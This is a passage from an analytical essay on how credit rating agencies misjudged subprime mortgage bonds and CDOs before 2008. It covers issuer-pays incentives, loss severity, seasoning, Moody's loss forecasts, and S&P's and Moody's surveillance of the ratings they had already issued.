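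Fees could explain the decline in standards, which coincided with the peak in new deals. The agencies may also have been slow to learn. Loans from 2001 and 2002 had fairly high early defaults, which could have made the agencies stricter over the next few years. Early defaults were low on loans from 2003 to 2005, which could have led the agencies to relax their standards just as risk was rising. Slow learning explains the stricter standards before 2005 more easily than fees do, because the market was already growing quickly then and the agencies already had fees to protect.

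In every year from 2001 to 2007, deals with many low-documentation loans had more early defaults than other deals with the same level of credit support. The competition of the boom years therefore cannot be the only cause of this rating error. The problem got worse for subprime deals after 2004, which is consistent with either growing pressure from banks or the declining quality of those loans.

Agencies may also have favored their largest clients. Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan found that large issuers of mortgage securities received more generous ratings, particularly between 2004 and 2006, and that their securities later performed worse. Ashcraft and colleagues point out that this research could not control for the underlying loans or the structure of the deals. Large issuers might have earned better ratings with loans that looked safer at the time, although the securities' later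 performance is evidence against this explanation. Griffin and colleagues add that large issuers paid higher interest, so investors seem to have partly recognized the risk.

### The case that fees were not the main cause

The agencies denied trading ratings for business. In October 2008, S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts and that the SEC had found no sign that S&P compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang, whose research is damaging to S&P, accepted in 2009 that direct evidence of mishandling was mostly limited to a few embarrassing emails among the more than two million the SEC had examined. The Justice Department later sued S&P for inflating ratings to protect its revenue, and S&P settled in 2015 for $1.5 billion.

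Sharma, like Moody's executives, blamed a fall in house prices that almost no one had expected. Michael Kanef of Moody's said the agency had raised the credit protection it required on subprime pools by about 30% between 2003 and 2006. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* confirms that both agencies began warning publicly about the mortgage market as early as 2003. The increase in protection is consistent with Ashcraft and colleagues' findings, since most of it came before 2005 and the sharpest rise in risk came afterward. The warnings are harder to use as a defense, because they show that the agencies recognized some of the danger but continued to issue AAA ratings on much the same terms.

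Losses at the banks are better evidence of honest error. By October 2008, Citigroup had written off $34.1 billion on CDOs of asset-backed securities, and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion. If banks had generally known that these ratings were inflated, they would have had good reason to sell their holdings. Still, the bankers who negotiated ratings did not necessarily decide what their banks kept, and their own pay could depend on closing deals. One of them answered Michalek's objections with "IBGYBG", short for "I'll be gone, you'll be gone".

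Mortgage ratings were also informative. Ashcraft and colleagues found that deals with more credit support generally had more defaults, as expected if the agencies had correctly identified the riskier pools. The researchers' measures of risk and deal structure explained more than half of the variation in support among subprime deals. Agencies that sold ratings to anyone who paid would not have produced this pattern, but agencies that loosened their requirements by a similar amount for every deal could have, because riskier pools would still have had more support than safer ones.

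Benmelech and Dlugosz put more weight on model error than on ratings shopping. All three agencies underestimated how strongly defaults depended on the national economy, and a second rating offers little protection against a mistake that both raters make. This explanation fits CDOs of mortgage bonds especially well, because Hull and White's calculations suggest that most of these CDOs' AAA ratings would have been unsound even if committees had followed the models exactly. Competition can't be ruled out as a cause, though, because agencies also compete when they choose their models, and the low correlations they assumed helped keep these deals profitable.

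### Whether ending issuer-pays would have helped

Lucas accepts that issuers shop for ratings and that this inflates them, but he denies that ending the issuer-pays model would make ratings accurate. His evidence comes from the two years after June 2007, when almost no one was issuing subprime bonds or CDOs backed by them. S&P had hardly any new deals to win in this market and needed to repair its badly damaged reputation, but its ratings remained far too high. In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS expected 292 of the 400 subprime bonds in a widely followed set of market indexes to lose principal. S&P still rated 96 of those 292 bonds investment grade, 24 of them AAA. More bonds eventually defaulted than UBS had predicted.

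Lucas concludes that S&P kept these ratings high because its analysts lacked the necessary skill. He thinks it unlikely that S&P was trying to avoid offending banks that might take other business elsewhere, because the banks were writing off their own subprime holdings and publishing forecasts much gloomier than S&P's. Lucas is not a neutral judge of S&P, since he was a CDO analyst at UBS until 2008 and then worked for ten years at Moody's, S&P's main rival.

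S&P's slowness could reflect reluctance as well as lack of skill. Downgrading a bond from AAA to near default means admitting a serious mistake, which an agency may be reluctant to do even when no fee is at stake. Lucas himself notes that investors dislike downgrades of bonds they already own, partly because regulators may then require them to hold more capital.

Lucas's argument also puts much of the blame on the issuer-pays model, because he believes that decades of earning money without having to please investors weakened S&P's analytical skills. If so, paying the same analysts differently would not quickly restore those skills. Assigning agencies to deals at random for a fixed fee, as some reformers have proposed, might encourage them to cut costs. Lucas would instead cap an agency's income from issuers' rating fees at what it earns from selling research to investors. When he wrote, the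 agencies earned about twenty times as much from issuers.

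## Why rating errors stayed hidden while house prices rose

An overrated mortgage bond could pay its holders in full for a year or more. Bad loans took months to default, and a default took many more months to cause a loss. While house prices were rising, many bad loans never defaulted, because borrowers who could not make their payments could sell the house or refinance. The agencies' record therefore looked good in the years when their errors were growing.

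### From a missed payment to a loss on a bond

The table follows a hypothetical $200,000 subprime loan made in June 2006. The dates up to January 2008 are illustrative, since foreclosure takes much longer in some states than in others. Losses on real 2006 bonds jumped on the later dates, according to the staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

| Date | Months since the loan | Event |
|---|---|---|
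| June 2006 | 0 | The lender makes the loan and sells it into a pool |
| January 2007 | 7 | The borrower stops paying |
| April 2007 | 10 | The loan is 90 days late |
| July 2007 | 13 | Foreclosure begins |
| January 2008 | 19 | The trust takes ownership of the house |
| April 2008 | 22 | The house sells, the pool records a loss, and many Baa tranches fail to pay promised principal |
| October 2008 | 28 | Many more Baa tranches fail |
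| Spring 2009 | About 34 | Some Aaa tranches fail |

A trust doesn't know how much it has lost on a defaulted loan until the house sells. If it keeps $120,000 of a $200,000 loan after the costs of foreclosure and sale, it has lost $80,000, or 40% of the loan. Analysts call this percentage the loss severity. In July 2007 Moody's assumed a severity of 40% for most lenders' loans, in an announcement reproduced in Calculated Risk's *More Ratings News* (2007), a post on a housing finance blog. Two years later S&P expected 70% on subprime loans from 2006 and 2007, and some severities had already passed 100%, as International Business Times reported. With the same number of defaults, a severity of 70% makes total losses 75% larger than a severity of 40% does. An analyst could count missed payments in early 2007, but the severity depended on what houses would sell for a year or two later.

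Missed payments therefore ran far ahead of losses. Moody's reported that 10.8% of 2006 subprime loans were at least 90 days late in May 2007, up from 7.9% in March, while losses to date came to only 0.30%. If three-quarters of the late loans defaulted with a severity of 40%, they would cost

10.8% × 0.75 × 0.40 ≈ 3.2%

of the pool, more than ten times the losses so far. Both assumptions are within the ranges that Moody's used that July. A loss of 0.30% would not have touched any bond in a typical deal. In the New Century pool, less than two months of excess spread could cover that much.

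Losses appeared sooner on second mortgages than on first mortgages. When a house sells, the second lender gets only what is left after the first lender has been repaid, which is often nothing. The companies collecting the payments therefore wrote off many second loans after six months of delinquency. One pool of second mortgages from the lender Long Beach lost $51.3 million in May 2007, more than three times its losses in all earlier months combined, according to Mortgage Daily. Weill (2010), in *Testimony of Nicolas Weill*, told the Commission that Moody's first broad action on 2006 bonds, in April 2007, covered second mortgages. Moody's did not act broadly on first mortgages until July.

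### Seasoning

A mortgage's chance of default rises and then falls as the loan ages, a pattern called seasoning. Few borrowers default in the first months, when their circumstances have had little time to change. Over the next two or three years, some lose jobs or get divorced, and most subprime borrowers face their first interest rate increase. The risk later falls because the weakest borrowers have left the pool and the others have usually built up some equity.

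Analysts use the seasoning of older pools to project losses on new ones:

projected lifetime loss = loss to date ÷ share of lifetime losses that normally appear by that age

The same early losses could come from a good pool or a very bad one, because a young pool's projected lifetime losses depend heavily on the share assumed to have occurred already. Suppose a pool has lost 0.30% after a year. If older pools had suffered 5% of their lifetime losses by that age, the projection is 6%. If they had suffered only 3%, it is 10%, enough to reach an average BBB− tranche. But if borrowers who would have defaulted anyway are now defaulting earlier, the right share might be 8%, which would lower the projection to 3.75%.

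S&P announced on July 10, 2007, that many bonds from late 2005 and 2006 "now have sufficient seasoning" to indicate that they would perform poorly, according to Calculated Risk's *S&P Changes Subprime Ratings Methodology* (2007). By then banks had sold all of the 2006 subprime bonds and many from 2007.

### How rising prices hid bad loans

Suppose a borrower owes $180,000 on a $200,000 house and can no longer make the payments. If the house has gained 10%, it sells for $220,000. After selling costs of 6%, the borrower receives about $207,000, repays the loan and keeps about $27,000. If the house has lost 10%, the sale brings in about $169,000 after the same costs, which is about $11,000 less than the debt. The borrower is equally unable to pay in both cases, but the first loan is recorded as repaid early and the second as a default.

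Refinancing hid a borrower's trouble even better than selling the house did, because the borrower stayed in debt. The new lender paid off the old loan, so the old pool recorded a full repayment. The refinanced debt then entered another pool as a new loan with no missed payments. If the borrower had also taken out cash, that money could cover the new payments for a while. Demyanyk and Van Hemert (2007), in *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, found that cash-out refinancings made up more than half of subprime loans in every year from 2001 to 2007.

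A pool's default rate is roughly the share of borrowers who get into trouble multiplied by the share of those borrowers who cannot sell or refinance. A pool in which more borrowers get into trouble can therefore easily have a lower default rate, if a larger share of them can sell or refinance.

| Pool | Borrowers in trouble | Of these, unable to sell or refinance | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
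| Older loans, moderate price growth | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Newer loans, rapid price growth | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| Newer loans, falling prices | 15% | 80% | 12% |

The newer pool has 50% more troubled borrowers than the older one but fewer defaults as long as house prices keep rising quickly. Someone who looked only at defaults would conclude that lending had improved. When prices fall, defaults among the same borrowers quadruple.

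### Loan quality fell every year

Demyanyk and Van Hemert tried to separate the quality of the loans from the effect of house prices. They used records on about 8.7 million subprime first mortgages made between 2001 and 2007, roughly half of all US subprime loans from those years. Their model estimated *P*, the chance that a loan in good standing would fall at least 60 days behind for the first time in a given month. In simplified form,

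ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = loan age + borrower and loan traits + economic conditions + vintage

where each term stands for that factor's estimated effect. Economic conditions include the change in local house prices and state unemployment since the lender made the loan. The vintage term measures how much more often one year's loans became delinquent than otherwise similar loans from another year, under the same conditions. Demyanyk and Van Hemert treat it as a measure of loan quality.

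Before any adjustment, loans made in 2001 had one of the worst delinquency records. Their borrowers had an average credit score of 601, compared with 618 in 2006, and paid an average interest rate of 9.7%. House prices were also rising slowly. After adjustment for these differences, 2001 was the best year, and each later year was worse than the one before. Delinquency had looked better in the middle of the boom because conditions were improving faster than the loans were getting worse.

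Slower house price growth then raised the odds of delinquency by 24% for 2006 loans and 39% for 2007 loans, compared with the average. None of the other measured changes had much effect. For instance, an increase of one standard deviation in a borrower's debts relative to income raised the odds by 14%, but the 2006 average was only 0.2 standard deviations above that of earlier years, so this change raised the odds by less than 3%. Fixed-rate loans and loans with full documentation also performed poorly, so avoiding the most notorious products would not have been enough.

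Demyanyk and Van Hemert re-estimated their model using only data through the end of 2005 and found the same steady decline in loan quality. This is good evidence that a rating agency with similar data could have found the trend before lenders made the 2006 loans. It is weaker evidence that the agency could have predicted the losses, because the data included few examples of falling house prices.

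The vintage term captures whatever the rest of the model doesn't explain, so it may include false information in the loan files or changes in how much a trait matters. The model assumes that each trait has the same effect every year. The data contradicted this most strongly for the loan-to-value ratio, because people who borrowed a large share of the home's value were riskier in 2006 and 2007 than in 2001. For setting credit support, though, knowing that loan quality was declining would have mattered more than knowing why.

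The extra interest charged to borrowers with high loan-to-value ratios grew over the period, which suggests that the banks buying the loans knew these borrowers were becoming riskier. But the overall gap between subprime and prime mortgage rates shrank.

### Early payment defaults

A rise in early payment defaults was the first sign that did not take years to appear. The Commission's staff define these as defaults in the first three months of a mortgage. A borrower who defaults that soon has usually not had time to lose a job or for the house to lose value. More likely, the loan was unaffordable from the start or the application was false. Rising prices also hide fewer of these defaults, because the borrower has had little time to sell or refinance.

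By January 2007, 4.62% of adjustable-rate subprime loans in 2006 securities had defaulted, according to research by the investment bank Friedman Billings Ramsey that National Mortgage News reported. That was 52% above the rate for 2005 loans at the same age and 137% above the rate for 2004 loans, which implies earlier rates of about 3.0% and 1.9%. Demands that lenders buy back loans that failed early had helped push a dozen subprime lenders into bankruptcy. As long as a lender could pay, a buyback removed the bad loan from the pool at no cost to bondholders, so buybacks also kept bad loans from showing up as losses in a bond's record.

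Calculated Risk's *Fitch on Subprime Early Defaults* (April 2007) described Fitch's review of loans that fell 90 days behind within their first year. Fitch found that credit scores alone had become a less important predictor than combinations of risks, particularly heavy borrowing and unverified income. This should have worried anyone relying on recent borrowers' higher average credit scores.

But early defaults were not enough to determine how much a pool would eventually lose. Two analysts quoted by Inman (2007), a real estate news service, attributed many of these defaults partly to fraud, which had traditionally done little damage to a pool after its first year. If they were right, the worst borrowers had defaulted early and the rest of the pool might be fine. Friedman Billings Ramsey, whose January figures were so bad, thought by April that the deterioration could be close to its peak,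 according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Deterioration in Credit Performance of Securitized Mortgages May be Close to Peaking* (2007).

### Moody's forecasts in early 2007

On January 18, 2007, Moody's reported that loans from late 2005 and early 2006 had much higher early foreclosures and losses than earlier loans had at the same age. It was still assessing whether the loans were worse or whether this was "merely a shifting forward of eventual defaults". On March 7 it wrote that it was generally too early to predict how the 2006 loans would perform, and that most bonds rated A or higher would be at risk only if performance deteriorated significantly.

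Later in March, Moody's examined what severe losses on mortgage bonds would do to CDOs. In one hypothetical case, 10% of a CDO's subprime bonds defaulted immediately, with only 20% of their value recovered, and the ratings of the others fell by four notches. Every tranche of the CDO would then be downgraded, and all those rated below AAA would fall below investment grade. Moody's did not present this as a forecast, but it shows why a reassuring outlook for bonds rated A or higher offered little comfort to CDO investors, because CDOs mostly held lower-rated bonds.

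On April 20, Moody's projected that most 2006 subprime pools would lose 6% to 8% and that few bonds rated A or higher would be downgraded. The closest comparison was loans from 2000, which had lost about 6% after six years. Moody's acknowledged that the 2006 loans had higher early losses and faced a worse outlook for house prices and refinancing.

That comparison made the 2006 loans look safer than they were. The 6% loss on the 2000 loans reflected a bad start followed by several years of rising house prices, which let many borrowers who got into trouble sell or refinance. The 2006 loans had a similar start, but house prices were already falling.

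Moody's raised its loss forecast repeatedly as house prices fell. Calculated Risk's *Moody's Increases Loss Forecasts on Some Mortgages* (2008) gives the two forecasts from 2008, and Mortgage Daily reported the one from 2009. The house price figures come from the Commission's staff.

| Date of forecast | Expected loss on 2006 subprime pools | Fall in national house prices from their peak |
|---|---|---|
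| April 2007 | 6% to 8% | 2% to 4% |
| January 2008 | 14% to 18% | About 15% |
| September 2008 | 22% | Between 15% and 31% |
| February 2009 | 28% to 32% | About 31% |

The forecast had roughly quadrupled in less than two years. Losses of 6% to 8% would not have reached an average BBB− tranche, which started to lose money at about 9%. Losses of 28% would have exceeded the 20.65% credit support of the AAA tranches in the New Century deal, though excess spread gave them some additional protection. By mid-2009, more than 80% of the lower-tranche Baa bonds from 2006 had failed to pay promised principal.

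Weill, who headed Moody's monitoring of mortgage bonds in 2007, defended the April forecast. He said that delinquencies on 2006 loans had closely followed those on loans from 2000 and 2001, and that only data from the second quarter of 2007 showed they were likely to become worse. This is a fair account of what delinquencies alone could show, but other evidence gave better reasons for a higher forecast. House prices had already started to fall, and Moody's own economic research company had forecast a national decline the previous October.

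Even in July 2007, Moody's treated borrowers who defaulted early as partly a separate group, who were often speculators, first-time buyers or people with a second loan on the house. It raised its expected losses on the other loans by only 20%. Later that year it found that almost 6% of subprime loans from the first half of 2007 had become delinquent within three months of securitization. These loans were clearly worse than those from 2006, but one of the heads of Moody's mortgage group still told the *Financial Times* that their ultimate performance "remains to be seen", as HousingWire (2007) reported.

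### Why a clean record can prove so little

Seasoning only delays the evidence, because loans and bonds eventually age. Rare events that affect every bond at once are a harder problem, because even a long record may contain almost no information about them.

Imagine 1,000 securities that investors believe are nearly riskless. In fact, each has a 2% chance of default every year. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a year without any is

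0.98^1,000 ≈ 0.0000000017

or about 2 in a billion. One clean year would be overwhelming evidence that the true risk was below 2%.

Now suppose that the securities default only in a downturn. Each year has a 5% chance of a downturn, in which each security has a 40% chance of default. The yearly risk of each security is still 5% × 40% = 2%. But the chance of ten years without a single default is now the chance of ten years without a downturn:

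0.95^10 ≈ 60%

An investor might initially have thought the securities were equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry this hidden risk. After ten years in which the risk never materialized, that investor should still put the chance that it exists at about 37%. It would take 58 such years to reduce that chance to 5%.

Adding more securities does not help. If *q* is the yearly chance of a downturn, *d* the chance that a security defaults in one, and *N* the number of securities, then

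chance of a clean year = (1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *d*)^*N*

The second term is the chance that a downturn comes and every security survives it. It soon becomes negligible as *N* grows, while the first term does not change.

| Number of securities | Clean year if defaults are independent | Clean year if defaults need a downturn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 100 | 13% | 95% |
| 1,000 | About 2 in a billion | 95% |

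The 1,000 securities provide 1,000 separate tests in the independent case but share a single test in the downturn case, and in most years that test does not occur because there is no downturn. Engineers call multiple failures from one shared source a common-cause failure. The Gaussian formula used for CDOs has a similar effect at high correlations, although it treats the economy as varying gradually rather than switching between two states.

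Once a downturn arrives, a sample of 1,000 securities is large enough to estimate *d* to within about three percentage points. It would still provide very little information about *q*, the yearly chance of a downturn, because one downturn in ten years is compatible with a yearly chance anywhere from less than 1% to more than 40%.

A few ordinary defaults can make the record even more misleading. Suppose that one security in 1,000 also fails each year for reasons of its own. Over ten years without a downturn, a group of 1,000 securities would have about ten defaults. A statistician who assumed that defaults were independent would estimate a yearly default rate of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. The actual long-run rate, including downturns, would be about 2.1%, or some twenty times the estimate. Adding more securities from the same ten years would narrow the interval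 without correcting the estimate.

McDaniel and Yoshizawa told the Senate that before the crisis, investment-grade structured bonds had suffered somewhat lower losses on average than investment-grade corporate bonds, which led many investors to see structured bonds as safer. The Moody's study of structured bonds that they cite covered 1993 to 2006, a period that included a recession in 2001 but no large national fall in house prices. If such a fall had a 5% chance of happening each year, fourteen years would pass without one about half the time.

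## How agencies monitored ratings they had already issued

Moody's and S&P promised to keep checking a rating for as long as the bond existed. Each agency charged issuers an annual fee for this work, called surveillance, and had a separate division to do it. An agency that found it had rated a bond too highly could downgrade it before investors lost money.

Griffin and Tang quote S&P's reports on new CDOs, in which the agency said it would assess "whether the rated notes are performing within the initial parameters and assumptions". An analyst who did only this would compare a pool's performance with the agency's original expectations, without asking whether those expectations still made sense.

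### From monthly data to a new rating

For a mortgage bond, surveillance generally went as follows:

1. Collect the month's data on the pool, including how many loans were late, how late they were, and the losses so far.
2. Assume what share of the loans at each stage of lateness will default, and how much each default will cost.
3. Add the defaults expected among borrowers who are still paying, to get a new estimate of the pool's remaining losses.
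4. Divide each tranche's credit support by that estimate.
5. Flag the tranche if the ratio is too low for its rating.
6. Have an analyst investigate the flagged tranche and take it to a committee, which decides whether to change the rating.

Suppose a pool started with $1 billion of subprime loans and has $800 million left after a year. The default rates in this example are hypothetical.

| Loans | Balance | Share assumed to default | Expected defaults |
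|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 89 days late | $20 million | 50% | $10 million |
| 90 or more days late | $30 million | 70% | $21 million |
| In foreclosure | $30 million | 80% | $24 million |
| House already repossessed | $10 million | 100% | $10 million |
| All other loans | $710 million | 10% | $71 million |
| Total | $800 million | | $136 million |

If each default costs 40% of the loan, the pool will lose another $54.4 million. A BBB tranche with $80 million of credit support has about 1.5 times that amount (80 / 54.4). If the agency requires a ratio of 1.25 for a BBB rating, it takes no action.

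If the analyst instead expects house prices to fall, and therefore assumes that 20% of the other loans will default with a 60% loss on each, expected losses rise to $124 million and the ratio falls to 0.64. The tranche will then probably lose everything. The same monthly data can justify either no action or a severe downgrade, depending on what the analyst assumes about house prices.

S&P had early evidence that losses on defaulted mortgages were rising. In September 2006, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, an S&P employee wrote that the head of mortgage surveillance was seeing losses in the "high 40's – low 50%" range on individual loans. The employee wanted to publish the data but thought it might be "too much of a powder keg". In the example above, raising the loss on each default from 40% to 50% lowers the ratio to 1.18, which flags the tranche.

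### The decision not to retest mortgage bonds

In July 2006, S&P changed its subprime model to require 40% more loss protection for investment-grade bonds in new deals. Senate investigators found that Moody's settled on an increase of about 30% at around the same time, although Moody's said it had raised its requirement gradually between 2003 and 2006. Neither agency applied its revised method to existing subprime bonds in 2006 or the first half of 2007.

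The New Century pool, which was already paying bondholders in July 2006, gives a rough idea of what a retest could have meant. One of its BBB tranches had credit support of 3.90%. If that was just enough under the old model, a 40% increase would have raised the requirement to 5.46%. Even the next tranche up had only 5.15%, so it too would have missed the new BBB standard. (This leaves out excess spread.)

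S&P announced in an email in June 2006 that it would not change an existing deal's rating unless the deal's performance and projected credit support got worse. It denied that it "grandfathered" existing deals, which would mean keeping them under the old rules, but said there was no "absolute and direct link" between a new rating model and the actions of its surveillance group.

In October 2005, an S&P manager explained that S&P had usually applied new criteria to an old deal only if the deal's performance had already raised concerns. The manager gave three reasons: S&P had too few people, the surveillance group lacked some of the models it needed, and widespread rating changes could disrupt the market. Several S&P managers and analysts told the Senate investigators that these were the real reasons. Deutsche Bank's head CDO trader thought the agencies knew that retesting old deals would lead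 to significant downgrades and "did not want to upset the apple cart".

Moody's had similar constraints. According to an S&P email from March 2006, the official Moody's line was that it reviewed old deals using new criteria, but an unnamed person admitted that Moody's lacked the resources to review thousands of them. This account is secondhand, but the minutes of a Moody's credit committee from March 2008 also attribute selective reviews to "resource constraints". Both documents are in the hearing record for *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

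Raiter told the Senate that S&P's surveillance manager refused to use the rating model on existing bonds. According to Raiter, the resistance came from senior managers, who feared that re-rating would make ratings more volatile and could cost S&P revenue. He believes that if S&P had re-rated older deals when it adjusted its model in March 2005, it would have issued downgrades or warnings that year, which would have reduced demand for similar bonds.

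An internal email from that month partly supports this. Its writer said S&P had known "for some time" that it needed to require more support for subprime bonds rated BB and B, and for Alt-A bonds rated BBB and below. A retest in 2005 would therefore have given investors some warning, but probably mostly about the lower tranches. The email gives no sign that S&P's tests had found a problem with AAA bonds.

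### The debate over Evaluator 3

S&P's CDO group spent more than a year on the same question. In the summer of 2005 it seemed ready to release Evaluator 3 (E3), a new version of its software for simulating defaults in a CDO's pool. In June the head of the group asked what to do about the CDOs that S&P had already rated. Some colleagues wanted to exempt most of them, while others wanted to run them all through E3. S&P had neither the models nor the staff to run them all, and not everyone thought doing so would be "the responsible thing to do to the market".

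In July an S&P employee called the matter an "intractable mess". By November the delay was also hurting banks. A Morgan Stanley banker complained that the bank's lawyers would not let it send investors anything with an S&P rating until S&P decided how to treat existing and pending deals.

S&P tried to solve the problem with tolerance bands, which let an old rating stand if E3 gave a similar result. In December one employee expected arrangers to be "quite happy" to hear that their deals were within the band, and another wanted to write a "politically correct" message about the bands for people outside S&P. According to a February 2006 email, the bands had provided some cushion against rating changes but had also caused confusion because S&P had not been open about them. At least one potential buyer lost interest in a deal after learning that S&P had used the old model.

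In a draft policy from May 2006, S&P planned to run most of its older CDOs through E3 in batches. It would review in detail only ratings that moved by more than three notches, so an AAA tranche that came out at AA− under E3 could keep its rating without such a review. If a larger gap came from poor performance by the CDO's assets, S&P would test the deal under the old model and leave the rating unchanged if it passed. If the gap came from differences between the models, a special committee would review it. It is unclear whether S&P carried out this plan.

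In March 2007 a senior executive asked why the mid-2006 change in criteria had not affected any existing deals, "especially given the magnitude of the change". The executive asked for a special meeting on the subject in July, when mass downgrades were already under way.

Even a full retest with E3 would have missed much of the risk. The software started from S&P's ratings of the mortgage bonds, which S&P had not retested either. Richard Gugliada, a former head of the CDO group, told the Senate investigators that S&P had assumed a 40% correlation between mortgage bonds (MacKenzie reports a somewhat lower figure) and that it should have assumed 80% or 90%.

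### Whether loan performance was a better guide

Both agencies told the Senate that they had not retested mortgage bonds because the loans' actual performance would predict losses better than a revised model. This argument is reasonable for older pools, because after three years a pool's record reflects things the loan files leave out, such as how carefully the lender chose its borrowers. Many borrowers in these pools had also built up equity by 2006.

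But many of the loans were less than a year old, and their record contained very little information. Suppose that $10 million of a three-month-old, $1 billion pool is seriously late. If 60% of those loans and 10% of the others eventually default, expected defaults are

$6 million + $99 million = $105 million

About 94% of the expected defaults would come from loans not yet seriously late. The surveillance analyst would have to assume a default rate for those loans, which is what the rating model was meant to estimate.

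S&P accepted this reasoning for new deals. It used the revised model for a deal that closed in August 2006 but not for one that closed in June, even though both might have held the same kinds of loans and neither would have had much of a record. This may have led some banks to rush to close deals before the change. Arturo Cifuentes, a former senior vice president at Moody's, told the Senate that failing to retest old deals created two classes of securities. Investors who saw the same rating on both could not tell that one had met a lower standard.

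Past performance also could not reflect a future fall in house prices. On October 4, 2006, Moody's Economy.com, a sister company of the rating agency, published *Housing Market Downturn in Full Swing*, and that month it forecast that national house prices would fall by just under 5%. Even a fall of this size could leave borrowers who owed 90% of their home's value unable to pay off the debt by selling, once they had paid selling costs of 6%. Moody's could have raised its assumed default rates for such borrowers before any of them missed a payment.

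By March 2007 the performance data had become much more informative. An S&P email put total delinquencies on 2006 subprime loans at about 13% after twelve months. S&P did not begin its mass downgrades until July, and its own surveillance rules help explain the delay. In July, a senior executive wrote to the head of mortgage surveillance that her group had been able to downgrade a bond "only after it has experienced realized losses". The group also preferred to lower a rating by no more than three notches at a time, and it left higher-rated bonds alone if they passed its stress tests.

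These rules undermine S&P's defense. Analysts had to wait for losses before acting, but a late loan could take a year or more to produce one. They therefore could not act on rising late payments, the most useful performance data they had. The three-notch limit caused further delay, because an AAA bond that deserved BB+ would have needed four separate downgrades.

The concern about disrupting markets has more merit. A downgrade from AA to BBB quintupled the capital a bank had to hold against a mortgage bond, so frequent changes could force investors to sell for little reason. This justifies ignoring small differences between models, but it is a poor reason to leave a rating unchanged when a bond falls far short of the new standard, because investors keep buying in reliance on the old rating and the eventual downgrade is larger.

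According to the Senate report, earlier downgrades could have deflated the housing bubble gradually. They might instead have caused buyers to flee in 2006, much as buyers did in 2007. Even then, if buying had stopped sooner, lenders would probably not have made many of the worst loans, since they depended on selling them.

In October 2007, an S&P employee proposed that S&P end grandfathering and retest, in batches, all deals it had rated within twelve months of a model change. This would have covered young pools, for which performance data was least useful, without making S&P retest every old deal.

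### Too few analysts

S&P's surveillance group for mortgage bonds was responsible for about 5,900 deals in the spring of 2006. Its head, Ernestine Warner, later told Senate investigators that she had enough resources, but at the time she had repeatedly complained of shortages. In June 2006 she reported a backlog of deals with out-of-date ratings, on top of a separate project covering 863 deals. In December, nearly 1,000 deals had data that was more than a month old. In February 2007 a colleague told her that the ratings were "not going to hold through 2007" and asked her to start discussing earlier downgrades. She wrote that her group could not even support its existing work.

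Part of the problem was that S&P used surveillance analysts to rate new deals. Susan Barnes, who ran the mortgage rating group from 2005 to 2007, said that almost half of the surveillance staff had spent up to a quarter of their time on this work. This took at most about 12% of the group's working hours.

In April 2007, S&P estimated that the group needed seven more full-time employees. The existing staff might have been large enough if it had ignored the 2006 bonds, which were in the most trouble. According to the Senate investigators, S&P rated more than 1,600 mortgage deals in 2006 and was earning record revenues, so it could easily have afforded the extra staff. The estimate covered only ordinary surveillance, however, and retesting every old deal would have taken more work.

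Moody's had about 26 people monitoring more than 13,000 CDO securities in 2007, or about 500 securities each. A reader of a draft Moody's article on CDO surveillance suggested leaving out the number of analysts, in case critics made the same calculation. McDaniel told the Senate that Moody's had open positions but could not fill them as fast as the market was growing. This explains some of the shortage, but Moody's could have rated fewer new deals.

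The SEC (2008) spent ten months examining Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Its staff found that the agencies' surveillance appeared to have been "less robust" than their initial rating work. They also found that none of the three had comprehensive written procedures specifically for rating RMBS and CDOs. SEC chairman Christopher Cox said the firms "often cut corners" when they were short of staff.

Surveillance staff also needed managers to accept their conclusions. Peter D'Erchia, who oversaw surveillance of all structured products at S&P, told the Senate investigators that in late 2006 he urged senior managers to downgrade many more subprime bonds. Joanne Rose, who ran the structured ratings business, disagreed. D'Erchia then received a disappointing performance review, which he attributed to this dispute, and he lost the surveillance job in a 2008 staff reduction.

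### Stricter assumptions in the surveillance group

A potential advantage of separating surveillance from rating was that surveillance analysts did not have to win business from banks. Griffin and Tang tested whether this affected analysts' judgment by comparing the assumptions that the surveillance and ratings groups at one agency made about the same CDOs. They do not name the agency, but the rating reports they describe are S&P's. The CDO surveillance group used the same model as the analysts who issued the ratings, unlike the mortgage surveillance group that Raiter described.

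The sample contained 355 CDOs issued between 2002 and 2007, each with a surveillance report within 180 days of its rating. To compare correlation assumptions, Griffin and Tang used the agency's own measure:

correlation measure = spread of pool outcomes with the assumed correlation ÷ spread with no correlation

where spread means the standard deviation. A value of 1 means that the assets are uncorrelated. The rating group's average was 1.78, and the surveillance group's was 0.116 higher, an increase of about 15% in the part above 1. The surveillance group assumed a higher correlation for 58.6% of the CDOs and a lower one for 38.9%.

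The surveillance group also generally judged the assets to be riskier. It rated them at least one notch lower than the rating group had for 36.8% of the CDOs, and at least one notch higher for 9.9%. The average difference was about a third of a notch. In a scenario severe enough to test an AAA rating, the rating group expected 32.5% of the average pool to default, and the surveillance group expected 1.6 percentage points more.

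The agency often rated a CDO before its manager had finished buying assets, so the pools could have changed between the two reports. But the differences remained for pools that were complete or nearly complete when the agency rated them. They also appeared before 2007, so the mortgage collapse cannot fully explain them.

Larger gaps in the correlation measure predicted more severe downgrades of AAA tranches. Each one-unit increase in the gap roughly doubled the odds of a more severe downgrade, but the average gap was only 0.116, which would raise the odds by about 9%. The gaps varied widely between CDOs, however. The published statistics imply a standard deviation of about 0.8, and an increase of that size would raise the odds by nearly 80%. The type of CDO mattered much more, with those made from asset-backed securities having about 19 times the odds of the comparison CDOs. Differences between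 the two groups' ratings of the assets did not predict downgrades.

These results suggest that the surveillance group made better assumptions about correlation, although it was commonly thought to have fewer staff and lower pay. Griffin and Tang attribute this to weaker conflicts of interest. That is plausible, but surveillance analysts also had the benefit of seeing more of the final pool.

Under the surveillance group's estimates, 19.7% of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's own test for AAA. Griffin and Tang conclude that the agency seems to have ignored these warnings. Their evidence for this is incomplete, because they report checking only that the agency had not downgraded the tranches before the first surveillance report. They would also need to show how long it waited after receiving the warnings.

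## The downgrades of 2007 and 2008 and how wrong the ratings were

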